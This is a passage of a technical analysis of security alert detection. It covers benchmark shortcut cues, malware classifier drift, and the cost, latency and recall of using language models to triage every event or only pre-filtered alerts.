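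A benchmark can also contain accidental cues that reveal which examples are attacks. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless records but in under 5% of attacks. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed strings appears in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless session. A rule that searched for those strings would have an AUC of 0.998. Such cues explain how a classifier based on word frequencies could be nearly perfect on either benchmark after training on it, but no better than chance on the other.

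### When normal behaviour changes

Even a fair test measures performance only for the period its data came from. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a boosted-tree malware detector on three months of files and tracked its performance over the next eleven. Its AUC, the usual summary score, never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold meant to give a 0.1% false positive rate gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Analysts would have received up to six times as many false alarms as they expected.

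Harmless software built with unfamiliar tools can cause many more false alarms. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on harmless files built with tools absent from its training data. It flagged 29.9% of them as malicious, compared with 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar tools. At that rate, a site that installed 1,000 files built with unfamiliar tools in a day would get about 300 false alarms instead of about one.

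Unlike these trained detectors, a prompted language model isn't trained on last year's network data, but its instructions can still go out of date, for example during a week of maintenance when settings changes are common. Canale recommends monitoring the alarm rate rather than the AUC for malware classifiers, and the same check would work for a prompted model.

### Can a language model read every event?

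Language models used to be far too expensive for monitoring at most sites, but prices have fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page, which recommends the model for high-volume classification, lists prices from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember.

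Suppose each event takes 500 input tokens, including the instructions, and a 20-token answer. A million events would then cost $50 for input and $10 for output. At the prices Kong and colleagues gave for GPT-4o, a million packets would have cost $420 to $1,420. Two details could change the new figure:

- Muse Ember charges only $0.004 per million tokens for input it has already stored. If 400 of the 500 tokens are repeated instructions, the total falls to about $22.
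- Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, points out that users can't turn off that model's reasoning. If it generates 300 tokens of reasoning per event, the total rises to $210.

A million events a day is about 12 a second, so if each call takes one second, about 12 calls must run at once. That load is manageable, so a site of this size can have a small language model read every event.

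A large company cannot run a language model on every event. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of security systems that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. At $60 per million events, processing ten billion a day would cost $600,000 daily and require about 116,000 simultaneous calls. Computing for Canale's conventional detectors costs less than $0.0003 per million events, about 200,000 times less.

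Language models are also too slow for some decisions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* that existing language-model systems take three to five seconds per alert. That is well within the one to five minutes a security centre typically allows per alert, but far too long for a protective relay, which must act within about 50 milliseconds.

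Even if prices fall, a model that reads every event separately also can't connect the steps of an attack, such as a login, a new credential and a file transfer. It can connect them only if they appear in the same prompt. Sun and colleagues note that a set of computer logs usually contains millions of events, far more than even a million-token prompt can hold, so other software must choose which events to put together.

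### Reading only what another detector passes on

Canale tested this alternative in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 log sources, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Rules and statistical detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 warning signals. Other software combined signals about the same person, device or program into 85 alerts, and a language model judged only those alerts.

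The table compares this with sending every event to a model. The left column assumes a cost of $60 per million events. The right column gives the cost for the version of Gemini 4 that Canale used, whose list price is 15 times that of Haiku 5.5. Both delay figures use the 0.9 seconds per call that Canale measured for a faster model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| | Every event | Alerts only |
|---|---|---|
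| Calls a day | 422,509 | 85 |
| Cost a day | About $25 | About $1 |
| Total time if calls run one after another | 4.4 days | 77 seconds |
| Attacks lost before the model | None | 34 of 73 |
| Attacks the model then dismissed | Not tested | 12 of 39 |

The first stage is fast and takes little compute, but it missed nearly half of the attacks. The recall of the whole system is R₁ × R₂, where R₁ is the recall of the first stage and R₂ is the share of the attacks passed to the language model that it keeps. This gives 39/73 × 27/39, or 37%. A perfect language model could not have raised the system's recall above 53%. Gemini 4 lowered recall but cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3.

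Improving the first stage helped more than using a better model. Canale tuned the rules, linked signals across related accounts and devices, and sent the most serious alerts directly to analysts. In three simulated periods, this system found 127 of 209 attacks, and Gemini 4 reduced its false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without filtering out any of the attacks found. In three further periods, Gemini 4 filtered out 4 of the 128 attacks found.

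The first stage still missed some attacks. The complete system caught 88% of the types of attack that Canale had used to tune the rules, but only 17% of the types kept out of the tuning. A language model might recognise a new attack from general knowledge, but not if the first stage discards the evidence.

The simulation also favoured Canale's detectors. It recorded every system with complete identity information and contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people would face. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source, the detectors caught the staged attacks only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

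Attacks are harder to detect in a larger organization. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, one of the better conventional systems found 62% of attacks in the simulated company, but only 32% when the company was ten times larger. The system needed about the same amount of computation per event, but each attack was hidden among ten times as much harmless activity.

### What cheaper and faster models change

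Supporters of language models can argue that these limits are temporary. Willison notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and that Haiku 5.5 came out about a year later at a tenth of the price. The new model splits the same text into about 25% more tokens, so the cost of processing that text fell roughly eightfold. Another fall of that size would cut the cost of reading ten billion events from $600,000 to about $75,000 a day. Speed can improve too. Zhao and colleagues use a small routing step that classifies an alert in about a quarter of a second.

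Prices can also rise. Willison reports that Google scheduled the price of two larger versions of Gemini 4 to double on December 1, 2026. The cheapest models may also be less accurate than expensive ones. Sun and colleagues got their best results on the easiest logs with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when they tested it.

A more promising use of cheap models is to check more alerts, so that the first stage can be looser and miss fewer attacks. In Canale's ten simulated periods, a detector that combined signals found 62% of attacks with 30 false alarms a day, while simple signatures found 73% with 4,640. By a rough estimate, having Gemini 4 check all the signature alerts would cost about $55 a day at the measured cost per call, which most companies could afford.

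Suppose Gemini 4 treated those alerts as it treated the others, dismissing about 90% of the false alarms and 31% of the detected attacks. The share of attacks reaching an analyst would rise from about 43% to 50%, but the number of false alarms reaching an analyst would rise from about 3 to 470 a day. To reduce that number to ten a day, the model would have to dismiss 99.8% of the false alarms without dismissing more of the attacks.
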